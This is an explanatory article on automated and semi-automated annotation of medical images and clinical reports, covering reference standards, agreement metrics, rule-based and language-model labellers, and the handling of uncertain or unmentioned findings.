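# Automated and semi-automated annotation of medical data, and where its labels need human verification

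## Medical labels and how models came to produce them

Medical data annotation means labelling clinical material, such as X-rays, CT scans, radiology reports and doctors' notes, to train or test computer models. Clinicians once did nearly all of it by hand. Since about 2017, programs have done a growing share, first for chest X-rays and later for other scans and clinical text, and clinicians have moved towards checking the programs' output.

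### Four kinds of label

The simplest label records whether a finding is present in an image. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, labeled for 14 observations. One X-ray might be labeled "positive" for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and "negative" for pneumothorax (air around the lung). A label can also be "uncertain", or "blank" if the radiologist's report does not mention the observation.

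An outline, or segmentation mask, shows where something is. *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (Xu, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) defines segmentation as assigning a category to every pixel of an image or every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a scan. The largest example here is AbdomenAtlas 1.1, which Li, Yuille and Zhou built from 9,262 CT volumes (*How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?*, 2025). Its masks mark the liver, the pancreas, the aorta and 22 other structures.

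Other labels are values or diagnoses extracted from a clinical note. For *MedCalc-Bench*, a test of medical calculation, Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) needed facts such as a patient's age or creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function) from each note. Some extractions require medical knowledge. For example, a blood pressure of 160/100 mmHg implies hypertension even if the word never appears in the note.

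The last kind of label, a computed answer, comes from the same dataset. The HEART score, for example, estimates cardiac risk in patients with chest pain by adding points, such as two if the patient is over 65 and two for a significant change in one part of the heart tracing. A computed label can be wrong even when every extracted value is right, because the code that calculates it can contain errors. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) documents more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculator code.

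### Why expert labels are scarce

Too few people are able to label the many medical images available. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* cites a World Health Organization estimate of 3.6 billion imaging procedures a year. Ordinary photo collections rely on paid crowdworkers for labels, but Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, ruled this out for X-rays because annotators without medical training cannot recognise the pathology. *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets* points out that MRI is even harder to label because its soft-tissue contrast allows finer diagnoses and each examination includes several image sequences that the annotator has to look through.

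Outlines take the most time to produce. Li and colleagues estimate that a trained radiologist needs 30 to 60 minutes per organ per CT volume, and that annotating their whole dataset by hand would have taken 247,000 hours. That total works out to about an hour for each of the dataset's 251,323 masks, which is the top of the range. At 30 minutes per mask, the total would be about half as large.

Even the lower figure may be too high for some projects. *WORD* (2021) describes a set of abdominal CT scans in which annotators took 1.2 to 2.6 hours per volume to outline 16 organs from scratch. Checking and discussing the result took another 0.4 to 1.0 hours, for a total of 6 to 13.5 minutes per organ. Differences in organs, software and required precision could explain part of the gap, so timing a few dozen of a project's own cases would be a better basis for its budget than using either number.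 The conclusion still holds at the lower rate, because 9,262 volumes at the *WORD* pace would take roughly 15,000 to 33,000 hours, for 16 organs instead of 25.

Text is faster to label but still takes substantial time. In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) estimate that entity and relation labels take 1 to 3 minutes per chest X-ray report. At that rate, 50,000 reports need 800 to 2,500 expert hours. The labels mark each body part and observation in the text, whether the observation is present, absent or uncertain, and how the marked items are related.

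### Reference standards, pseudo-labels and pre-annotations

A reference standard is the label that a project treats as correct for a case, together with the procedure that produced it. Many papers call this "ground truth", a term that does not indicate the procedure. The 500 studies in the *CheXpert* test set have image-derived labels, set by the consensus of five radiologists who looked at the X-rays. The training images have report-derived labels, which a program extracted from the reports that radiologists wrote at the time of care. A report and an image do not always support the same label, a problem that *VisualCheXbert* (2021) addresses.

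A pseudo-label is a model's output that developers use as a training label, as if a human had made it. *MRISegmentator-Abdomen* (2024) used pseudo-labels to get outlines of 62 structures on MRI. Its developers had a tool, TotalSegmentator, that worked on CT, so they converted the MRI volumes into synthetic CT, ran the tool, and mapped the resulting masks back onto the MRI. They then trained a new network on these masks to label further volumes.

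A pre-annotation is a model's suggestion that a human then accepts, edits or rejects. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,000 chest X-rays to three radiologists, along with labels that language models had drawn from the reports. The radiologists judged each case independently, and in 619 cases at least two of the three did not fully agree with the suggested labels.

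In a fully automatic pipeline, no person looks at individual labels before use. In a semi-automatic pipeline, people check or correct some or all of the labels, so readers cannot infer from the term alone what share a person has seen. For AbdomenAtlas, radiologists revised the masks in the volumes and regions that a score ranked as most important, the model learned from the revisions, and the cycle repeated until no major corrections remained. For *MRISegmentator-Abdomen*, a resident verified one image sequence per patient in 60 of 135 patients.

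### Measuring whether labels are right

Suppose a labeller, the program or model that assigns the labels, marks 1,000 chest X-rays for pneumothorax, and the reference standard says that 100 of them have it. The numbers are invented:

| | Reference: present | Reference: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller: present | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Labeller: absent | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

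Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the labeller finds, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of cases without the finding that it leaves unmarked, here 855 of 900, or 0.95. Positive predictive value is the share of its positive labels that are right, here 90 of 135, or 0.67. Papers on text labelling usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision", and combine the two in their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is 0.77 here.

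Positive predictive value depends on how common the finding is. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 100 of 10,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, the labeller still finds 90 of them but also wrongly marks 495 of the other 9,900. Its positive predictive value falls to 90 in 585, or 0.15. A labeller that performs well on a test sample where the finding is common can therefore produce mostly false positives in an ordinary hospital archive.

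Kappa measures agreement between two labellers after correcting for the agreement expected by chance. With observed agreement p_o and chance agreement p_e, it is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the table, the labeller and the reference agree on 945 of 1,000 cases, so p_o is 0.945. The labeller marks 13.5% of cases "present" and the reference marks 10%, so they would agree by chance on 0.135 × 0.10 + 0.865 × 0.90 = 0.792 of cases. Kappa is (0.945 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792), or 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

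A comparison of chest CT labels shows why correcting for chance matters. *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) compared the published labels of CT-RATE, a public chest CT dataset, with labels that the language model GPT-5.4 produced from the same 24,434 reports. Over all 18 findings, the two sets agreed on 96.4% of labels, with a kappa of 0.884. For lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), they agreed on 79.4%, but kappa was only 0.309. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement. The pooled results did not show how poor the agreement on this finding was.

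Experts also fall short of perfect agreement, which would be a kappa of 1. When Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with the majority vote, kappa was 0.809 for hiatal hernia and only 0.484 for airspace opacity. Those values are slightly inflated because each radiologist's own vote counted towards the majority.

The usual measure for outlines is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical outlines). If an expert marks 1,100 voxels as tumour, a model marks 900, and they share 800, the score is 1,600 / 2,000, or 0.80. Missing the same number of voxels lowers the score more for a small structure than for a large one. A model that misses 50 voxels of a 10,000-voxel organ but makes no other errors scores 0.997, while one that misses 50 voxels of a 100-voxel lesion scores 0.67.

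### From rules to general models

The first large collections depended on hand-written rules. Wang and colleagues searched radiology reports for eight diseases, removed negated or hedged mentions, and attached the resulting labels to 108,948 X-rays. On reports that people had already annotated, overall precision was 0.90 and recall 0.91, but recall for lung masses was only 0.40, measured on just 15 positive reports. *CheXpert* followed in 2019, with labels for 14 observations and an explicit "uncertain" class. That year, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues also applied the *CheXpert* rules and a second rule-based tool to the reports behind 377,110 images from a Boston hospital (*MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, 2019).

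Rules written at one hospital performed worse on another's reports, at least for hedged language. The *CheXpert* rules, which Irvin and colleagues wrote at Stanford, detected uncertain mentions of pneumonia with an F1 score of 0.817 on Stanford reports, but 0.473 on the 687 Boston reports that a radiologist labelled for Johnson and colleagues.

Trained text classifiers came next. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) trained BERT, a language model that developers can adapt to a narrow task, on the output of the *CheXpert* rules, then refined it on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists. On the Boston reports, the resulting model reached an average F1 of 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the rules and 0.805 for a radiologist. It labelled 190,460 reports in about 18 minutes on one graphics processor, a job that would take a person more than 3,000 hours at one minute per report.

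Large language models did not obviously improve accuracy on this task. *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* (Abdullah and Kim, 2025) adapted a small one to the Boston reports and measured an average F1 of 0.901, against 0.905 for *CheXbert*. (*CheXbert* reports 0.798 in its own paper on what appear to be the same 687 reports, presumably because the two papers average differently. F1 scores from different papers are often not comparable.) The bigger change was in effort, because rules and classifiers needed new engineering or training for each new set of labels, while a general language model needs a written instruction. *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* filtered brain MRI reports by keyword and had GPT-4 answer yes or no for each of 52 diagnoses.

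Image models developed similarly. U-Net, a neural network design from 2015, became the standard for medical segmentation, but each network learned only the structures in its own training set. TotalSegmentator extended the approach to 104 structures in CT. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is more general. Its developers trained it on 11 million ordinary photographs and more than a billion masks, and it outlines whatever a user indicates with a point or a box. Xu and colleagues describe the medical versions that followed, such as MedSAM. For common organs, a project can now start from a usable draft segmentation.

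### The pipeline in outline

Most projects that combine models with human checking go through five stages: generate, route, review, audit and release.

When generating labels, a labeller proposes one for every case, but it should also be able to abstain by returning "cannot be determined" instead of a forced yes or no.

Routing determines which proposed labels the project accepts automatically and which go to a human. Shetty and colleagues, for instance, set a confidence threshold for each type of entity and send a report to an expert if too many of its labels fall below their thresholds. In their tests, this automated 55 to 90% of reports, with entity match scores (correct entities as a share of all correct, spurious and missed ones) of 0.86 to 0.92.

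Reviewers then look at the cases that reach them, usually with the pre-annotation on screen. This exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it. The result is undercorrection, meaning that reviewers leave wrong suggestions in place. The *WORD* annotators worked from scratch partly because a model's draft could sway their decisions where organ boundaries are faint. A safeguard that takes less work is blind re-annotation, in which someone labels a sample of cases again without seeing the existing label or the model's suggestion. When labels disagree, another expert or a panel resolves the disagreement, which is called adjudication.

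An audit estimates the error that remains, and it has to include the labels that no one reviewed. In another invented example, 10,000 reports have one label each. The routing rule accepts 7,000 automatically, and 210 of those (3%) are wrong. Reviewers receive the other 3,000, of which 600 are wrong, and correct 480, leaving 120 errors. The final set has 330 errors, a rate of 3.3%, and nearly two thirds of them are among the labels that no one reviewed.

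An audit should also separate random errors, such as a tired reviewer clicking the wrong box, from systematic ones, which recur in the same direction on the same kind of case. The errors in CT-RATE's lymphadenopathy labels look partly systematic, since Yamagishi and colleagues found positive labels on reports that mentioned only small, nonspecific lymph nodes.

When labels are released, they go into a training set or a test set, ideally with a record of how each one was produced. Less error is acceptable in a test set. A model can often learn from training labels that include some mistakes, but a wrong test label means that a correct answer is scored as wrong for every model evaluated on it.

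## Deciding what the correct label is

A labeller can read a report correctly and still produce the wrong label for the image. *VisualCheXbert* gives an example from the *CheXpert* test set. One report mentions "decreased pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs), so a radiologist who read only the report labelled edema as positive, while the radiologists who saw only the X-ray labelled it as negative. The report's author evidently knew what an earlier X-ray had shown, but the image readers had no earlier X-ray for comparison.

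Both labels are defensible, and a better language model would not resolve the conflict. A project therefore has to choose its reference standard before it automates anything, because it cannot measure the labeller's accuracy without one.

### The candidates

The radiology report is the easiest reference standard to obtain because it already exists. The radiologist who wrote it usually knew why the patient needed the scan and could look at previous scans, which can settle what a shadow on the image means. However, radiologists write reports to answer a clinical question, and they leave out much of what they see. In intensive care, where patients have one X-ray after another, radiologists often do not mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed.

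An expert who labels the image alone has the same information as an image model, so image-derived labels are a natural choice for testing what a model can detect. But they cost far more than report-derived labels, and some findings are hard to tell apart without the patient's history.

A reader can also label from both the image and the report. This gives the reader the most information, but they may simply follow the report. Radiologists labelled the X-rays from a group of Nanjing hospitals this way for *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025). The labels for two other collections in the same benchmark came from routine reports alone, so part of any difference in a model's scores across these sites may come from the labels.

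A panel reduces the influence of any one expert's habits. For *Ran Score* (2026), six thoracic radiologists independently labelled each of 450 reports, and a label needed at least four votes. Other projects send disagreements to an adjudicator, which is cheaper but gives one person a large influence on the result. Neither method gives the experts information they lack. For example, five radiologists who see only one X-ray cannot tell whether edema has decreased.

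Pathology and follow-up can show what disease the patient actually had. A biopsy, for example, is better evidence of whether a lung nodule is cancer than any opinion about the image. But doctors tend to order biopsies only for suspicious cases. A disease can also develop or resolve between the scan and the test, and some tumours that a biopsy confirms are invisible on an X-ray. For many common findings, such as a slightly enlarged heart, no one orders a confirming test.

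The right source of labels depends on what the model is for. Image-derived labels suit a model that should flag visible abnormalities, report-derived labels suit one that should reproduce a radiologist's conclusion in context, and pathology-derived labels suit one that should predict disease.

### How far reports and images differ

In an early study, *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019), one group of radiologists labelled 1,000 chest X-rays and another group labelled the matching reports. Most of the reports described at least one abnormality. In 433 cases, the two sets of labels conflicted on whether the X-ray was abnormal at all.

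Which group of readers marked more cases depended on the finding. Image readers marked 121 enlarged hearts and report readers only 37, with little overlap between the two sets of cases. For consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid, pus or blood), image readers marked 143 cases and report readers 257. When a report mentioned a medical device, the image readers almost always saw it too, but the reports mentioned only 43% of the devices the image readers saw.

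Two radiologists reviewed a selection of the conflicts. In most of them, the report's author had left out things that did not affect care, such as existing devices, age-related changes in the spine and findings unchanged since the last scan. Other conflicts involved borderline findings or poor image quality, and outright mistakes were rare.

Because people read these reports, the results show roughly how well a text labeller could do if it read every report as a radiologist does. Measured against the image labels, the human readers' F1 score was 0.69 for "abnormal" and 0.17 for an enlarged heart. A text labeller can add further errors by misreading the report. For example, Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show a report that the *CheXpert* rules labelled positive for pneumonia although the radiologist had explicitly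 found no sign of it. A better labeller can fix such errors, but it cannot recover a finding that the radiologist never wrote down.

*VisualCheXbert* repeated the comparison on the 500 studies of the *CheXpert* test set. For an enlarged heart, kappa between report and image labels was 0.29 to 0.34, depending on how one counts uncertain labels. The labels disagreed most on "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a broader category that includes an enlarged heart. In 223 studies, the image label was positive and the report label negative. Most of this disagreement probably came from the instructions. Report readers had to mark only the most specific finding and leave the broader category blank, while image readers judged every category separately.

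The developers then tried to predict image labels from report text:

1. They trained an image model on the *CheXpert* X-rays and ran it on the X-rays from the Boston hospital.
2. They trained a text model to predict the image model's outputs from the matching Boston reports.
3. They fitted a statistical model that converted the text model's outputs into yes-or-no labels, using the radiologists' image labels from the test set. Each study's own label stayed out of the fit when they tested on it.

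The method's labels agreed with the image labels at an average F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the *CheXpert* rules. Its average F1 was also 0.12 higher than that of the radiologist who had read the reports, even if every "uncertain" label from that radiologist counts as correct. More than half of this 0.12 came from enlarged cardiomediastinum, where the method could gain simply by undoing the labelling instruction. On pleural effusion it did slightly worse than the radiologist. Labels of this kind are also estimates of what an X-ray probably shows, given a report like the one written for it, so they are a poor reference standard for a test set, though they may be good enough for training.

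A newer language model does not close the gap between report-derived and expert labels. In *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*, Kooklan (2026) compared labels that Claude Opus 4.5 drew from knee MRI reports with expert labels for 58 studies. The experts saw 24 tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, and the report labels included 23 of them. The experts also saw 35 joint effusions (excess fluid in the knee), but the report labels included only 18. Of the other 17, the model classified 13 as ruled out in the report and four as not mentioned. Some of those 13 could be reading errors, but the near-perfect result on ligament tears suggests that most reflect real differences in how much fluid a radiologist calls an effusion.

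### How the choice changes a model's score

Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, using 650 chest X-rays with reports from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled each X-ray without the report or the patient's history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the reports without the images. Two radiologists also labelled 735 X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. No senior radiologist settled disagreements there, and a finding counted as positive if either radiologist marked it positive.

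The table shows kappa for the Cambridge cases. This version of kappa gives partial credit when one label is "uncertain" and the other is definite.

| Finding | Two image readers | Two report readers | Final image label against report label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23–0.25 |
| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.22–0.24 |
| Lung opacity (any abnormally white area) | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.40–0.43 |
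| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54–0.56 |

Report readers can agree closely with each other and still assign labels that don't match the image. They agreed almost perfectly on consolidation, but the image readers did not label it positive in 63% of the cases that the report readers did. The senior radiologist said this was because telling consolidation from other kinds of opacity often takes clinical history, which the image readers did not have.

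The image readers also used the terms differently. On the Boston X-rays, one marked consolidation 181 times and lung opacity 23 times, while the other marked consolidation 40 times and lung opacity 150 times. They may often have seen the same white area and given it different names.

The image labels were not neutral either, even after adjudication. In the Cambridge set, one reader marked atelectasis in 44 X-rays and the other in 165. The final labels have the same numbers of positive, uncertain and negative cases as the second reader's, so the senior radiologist seems to have sided with that reader throughout. Those labels underlie one of the study's most striking results, that 123 of 165 image-positive atelectasis cases (75%) had no positive report label. The first reader marked fewer cases than were labelled positive from the reports (58 or 68, depending on the report reader), so the reports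 would look more complete against that reader's labels.

Fytas and colleagues then scored 34 models or model versions on the Cambridge X-rays. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For consolidation, the average AUC was 0.77 against image labels and 0.71 against report labels. A classifier from JF Healthcare ranked first against the image labels, with an AUC of 0.90, but thirteenth against the report labels, with 0.77.

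For atelectasis, the top model by the report labels also dropped, to ninth by the image labels. It was a version of GLoRIA, a model that learns from paired X-rays and reports. The leading models had similar scores with overlapping confidence intervals, and small differences can reorder such a group. This evidence is therefore weaker than the drop for consolidation, which is too large to explain that way. For pleural effusion, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.96.

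A single radiology report can yield different labels depending on which section is used. Radiologists usually describe what they see in a Findings section and summarise their conclusions in an Impression section. When Fytas and colleagues labelled the two sections of the Boston reports separately, they marked an enlarged heart as positive in 188 Findings sections but only 101 Impression sections. Kappa between the sections was 0.33 for pleural effusion and 0.20 for atelectasis. A project that uses report-derived labels has to specify which section they come from.

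All the annotators worked at one hospital, and most findings were too rare for the main analysis. The exact figures may not hold at other hospitals, but the drop for consolidation still shows that a model comparison can depend on the reference standard.

### When the report does not mention a finding

Reports seldom state that a finding is absent. The two Cambridge image readers judged pneumothorax absent in 638 and 644 of the 650 X-rays, about 98% to 99%. The report readers found an explicit statement of absence in only 121 and 131 reports, about one in five. Nearly all the others did not mention it. Reporting habits also vary. In the Boston set, 46% of Findings sections explicitly ruled out pneumothorax, but only 16% of Impression sections did.

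A project has to decide what such silence means, and the answer differs by finding. By the first report reader's labels, 521 Cambridge reports did not mention pneumothorax. The final image labels contain only four positive cases in total, so treating silence as "absent" would be wrong less than 1% of the time. For atelectasis, 590 reports were silent, and at least 121 of those X-rays had a positive image label, an error rate of about 21%. (Using the stricter image reader's labels, it would be 7% at most.)

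Discarding reports that don't mention a finding can leave too few negatives to train a classifier. For atelectasis, it would leave 58 positive reports and two negative ones. It is better to have an expert check a sample of the images from these reports, separately for each finding, and to treat an unmentioned finding as absent only where the error rate is acceptable.

### Why radiologists rejected most label sets in REVEAL-CXR

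The 1,000-case study by Wei and colleagues, which produced the REVEAL-CXR benchmark, shows how hard it is to interpret disagreement afterward. GPT-4o listed the abnormal findings in each report, and a smaller model, Phi-4-Reasoning, matched them to 12 labels. Radiologists reviewed the labels without seeing the report and could accept the whole set by choosing "Agree All". In 619 cases, most of the radiologists did not choose that option.

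That does not mean the language models were wrong 62% of the time. Radiologists could also choose "Agree Mostly", which they were instructed to do when the labels were plausible but a finding was subtle or debatable. They used this option inconsistently, so Wei and colleagues counted it as disagreement. The criterion is also strict because it applies to the whole set of labels. If a radiologist agreed with the suggestion for each of the 12 findings 92% of the time, independently, all 12 would match in 37% of cases, close to the 381 of 1,000 that passed.

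Some of the disagreement probably came from the language models. Phi-4 received only GPT-4o's list, so it could not recover anything GPT-4o had missed. Its instructions also gave atelectasis, a collapse of lung tissue, as an example of airspace opacity, but the project's own definition requires air spaces filled with fluid, pus, blood or cells. A radiologist who followed the definition could reject a label that the model had assigned as instructed.

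Missing information and differences in judgement also contributed. The radiologists lacked the patients' histories, and they disagreed with one another even though they saw the same images and suggestions. Agreement was lowest for airspace opacity (kappa 0.484). This finding was present in 85% of cases, and kappa can be misleadingly low for very common findings, but Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to how common a finding is, gave a similar 0.501.

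The strict criterion is probably the largest factor, followed by the unclear boundaries of airspace opacity. The study doesn't show how much the language models contributed, because nobody compared their labels with the report text. Having a person label a sample of the reports, as Olatunji and colleagues did for all of theirs, would have distinguished the models' errors in reading the reports from differences between the reports and the images.

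The final benchmark consists of 200 of the 381 cases that passed. It therefore leaves out the cases where radiologists most often disputed the labels, so models will probably score higher on it than on a full range of cases with the same findings.

### Definitions, indeterminate cases and abstention

These conflicts suggest that a written label definition should state what material the reader sees, including which section of the report and whether earlier scans are available. It should set thresholds where possible, as Wei and colleagues do in defining a lung nodule as up to 3 cm across and a mass as anything larger. It should also say whether a specific finding makes the broader category positive, and how to label each finding when the report doesn't mention it. "No finding" needs its own rule because a positive label there means something different from a positive label for a disease, as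 *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) points out. Human labelers and the language model should follow the same definition.

The definition should also include an "indeterminate" category for cases that experts cannot settle with the material they have. Forcing these cases into yes or no hides how much the results depend on them. For consolidation on the Boston X-rays, kappa between the two image readers was 0.04 if uncertain labels counted as disagreement and 0.64 if they counted as agreement. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) likewise argues for handling doubtful arthritis on knee X-rays explicitly.

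Many projects remove indeterminate cases before testing. *Ran Score* excluded them, and *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* treated them as missing for the finding in question. This is reasonable if the project reports how many it removed, but it makes the test easier by taking out hard cases. For training, a project can convert them all to yes or all to no, and the direction may matter little when such cases are rare. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* found no significant difference in AUC between counting uncertain labels as positive and as negative for X-rays of the arm and hand, but it had so few uncertain labels that it could have missed a real effect. Storing "indeterminate" as a separate value lets a project choose any of these options later, whereas it cannot be recovered from a forced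 yes or no.

Whether a labeller should abstain depends on the information it has. An expert may find an effusion obvious on an X-ray whose report does not mention it, so a program that reads only the report should return "not mentioned" and leave the label to the project's rule for unmentioned findings. If the text is contradictory or the relevant section is missing, the program should return "cannot be determined". It should do the same for a risk score when the note lacks a value that the formula needs. Keeping these answers distinct from "absent" lets the project send those cases to someone who has the image or the rest of the record.

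## Extracting labels from reports and clinical notes

Once a project has its definitions, it needs a labeller that can apply them to thousands of reports. Abdullah and Kim trace the rule-based labellers from NegEx, which used simple text patterns to detect negated findings, to NegBio, which used the grammatical structure of each sentence. The *CheXpert* labeller, which Irvin and colleagues developed from this line of work, has three stages:

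1. It searches the Impression section for phrases that radiologists listed for each observation.
2. It classifies each mention by checking for uncertainty, then for negation, then for uncertainty again with other rules. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.
3. It combines the mentions into one label. Any positive mention makes the label positive. Without one, an uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and a finding with only negative mentions is negative. A finding with no mention stays blank.

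The order of the checks matters because "cannot exclude pneumothorax" contains "exclude pneumothorax", which matches a negation rule. The labeller therefore checks for "cannot exclude" first and marks the finding uncertain.

A large language model takes a report and written instructions as input and returns the labels, without using a phrase list. Suppose a report has this Impression: "No pneumothorax. Cannot exclude pneumonia. The right pleural effusion seen in May has resolved. Heart size is stable." The table shows the likely labels if the model is instructed to label the patient's current state and is allowed to answer "uncertain" and "not mentioned".

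| Text | Rule-based labeller | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax. | Absent | Absent |
| Cannot exclude pneumonia. | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| The right pleural effusion seen in May has resolved. | Absent if the rules cover "has resolved", otherwise present | Absent |
| Heart size is stable. | Uncertain for an enlarged heart | Uncertain, or a guess |
| (Nothing about edema) | Blank | Not mentioned |

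The effusion sentence is the hardest for the rules, because they give a positive label to any wording their developers did not foresee. The heart sentence is harder for the language model, because a stable heart can be either normal or enlarged. A model may still choose one, and it has to if the instructions allow only yes or no.

On narrow tasks the gap between the two methods can be small. *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (2026) extracted the degree of narrowing in each artery, and kappa was 0.974 for a Llama language model and 0.946 for hand-written text patterns. (Against invasive angiography, which images the arteries directly, no language model exceeded 0.453, so most of the remaining disagreement lay outside the text extraction.)

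### Writing the label list and the prompt

Even a single label takes work to define. In *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports*, Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2025) tested models on sorting brain MRI reports into normal and abnormal, and on detecting seven kinds of abnormality. An expert panel refined the criteria for "abnormal" over five rounds, deciding for instance that brain shrinkage counts as abnormal only when it exceeds what is usual for the patient's age. Two neuroradiologists then agreed on 94.9% of reports, and a third settled the rest. The language models received a condensed version of the criteria, along with six example reports and their ideal outputs.

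The prompt also needs rules about which text counts. Yamagishi and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to use only the Findings and Impression sections and not to infer findings from the clinical context. In *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models*, Zhang, Vasudev and colleagues (2026) wanted a single label, "diseased" or "no disease". They told the model to count findings described with "possible" or "cannot exclude" as diseased, but not negated findings or past abnormalities.

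Pathology reports often have several sections that can conflict. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) prioritized the final diagnosis, followed by the addendum, the comment and the note. That order is reasonable if addenda mostly add detail, but it would keep outdated diagnoses at a hospital that uses addenda for corrections.

Developers usually revise a prompt several times after looking at its mistakes, so the reports they look at have to stay out of the test set. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label-Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) set aside about 80 training reports for revising the prompt, which they did in six rounds.

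### Structured output and synonyms

Most projects ask for the answer in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can check. Each field should have a fixed set of permitted values, including one for missing information. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) allowed "yes", "no" or "missing" for vascular invasion (tumour growth into blood vessels). A program can then reject any output that breaks the format and run the report again. It should also log reports that return nothing, such as the 12 of 24,446 that Yamagishi and colleagues lost to their provider's content filter.

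A language model can invent values even when its output has a valid format. *One state, many questions* (2026) used a language model to extract 17 fields from 8,138 cancer pathology reports. The model had to support every value with a verbatim quote, and a program checked that the quote appeared in the report. In each batch, 1 to 2% of records had imperfect quotes, which the developers repaired or dropped. This check takes little effort and is worth copying, but it catches only invented text. It would miss a model that misread "No pneumothorax" as positive, because the model could still quote the sentence perfectly.

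The next step is to map synonyms to one name. In *Med-AR* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), language models labeled chest X-ray reports from a long list of findings, with an extra field for anything not on it. Different models often put the same finding under different names. In 95% of the cases where a model left "effusion" empty but others filled it in, that model had used "pleural effusion".

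A lookup table can merge such names. Code should also apply the rule for parent findings, such as whether an enlarged heart makes "enlarged cardiomediastinum" positive, because a language model might apply it inconsistently.

### Uncertain and unmentioned findings

Irvin and colleagues tested five ways of using "uncertain" labels to train an image model. They measured AUC on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images:

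| Treatment of "uncertain" in training | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
| Count as negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Count as positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| Replace with a model's predicted probability | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 |
| Treat as a third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

Counting uncertain labels as positive gave the best result for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation. The test set was small and many of the confidence intervals overlap, so the exact ranking is not reliable. The poor consolidation result still makes sense, because uncertain labels were almost twice as common as positive ones (12.8% against 6.8%) and counting them as positive nearly tripled the number of positives.

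The upper-limb study mentioned earlier, *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, found no such effect, and its design helps explain why. GPT-4o read German reports on 6,903 X-ray examinations of the clavicle, elbow and thumb. Without being given worked examples, it marked each of 25 to 29 findings per report as true, false or uncertain. A medical student, supervised by a senior radiologist, then checked the labels for 1,371 test reports from the same hospital and 900 from another.

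Of GPT-4o's 61,488 labels, 98.6% were correct. But because each report had so many labels, only 71 to 86% of reports had no errors, depending on the body part and hospital. A student checked GPT-4o's labels against the text instead of labelling the reports without seeing them, so some errors may have gone unnoticed.

GPT-4o was much worse at recognising uncertainty. The checkers found uncertain labels in 238 test reports, and GPT-4o detected them in 147, or 62%. Among the clavicle reports from the first hospital, it detected two of nine. Such errors hardly affect overall accuracy because uncertain findings are rare.

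The researchers then trained one set of image models with "uncertain" counted as true and another with it counted as false. Only 765 of roughly 151,000 training and validation labels (about 0.5%) were marked uncertain, so the two sets of labels were almost identical. When GPT-4o missed a hedge, it labeled the finding true or false, and that label was the same in both sets. The result is weak evidence about findings such as consolidation, where hedging is common.

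The way uncertain labels are treated can also change how accurate a labeller appears. *GreenRFM* (2026) compared a language model's labels with the official labels of Merlin, an abdominal CT dataset. Kappa was 0.94 when uncertain labels were excluded, 0.43 when they were counted as negative, and 0.10 when they were counted as a separate category. The choice mattered less for training, where image models reached an AUC of 0.858 with uncertain labels excluded and 0.844 with them counted as negative.

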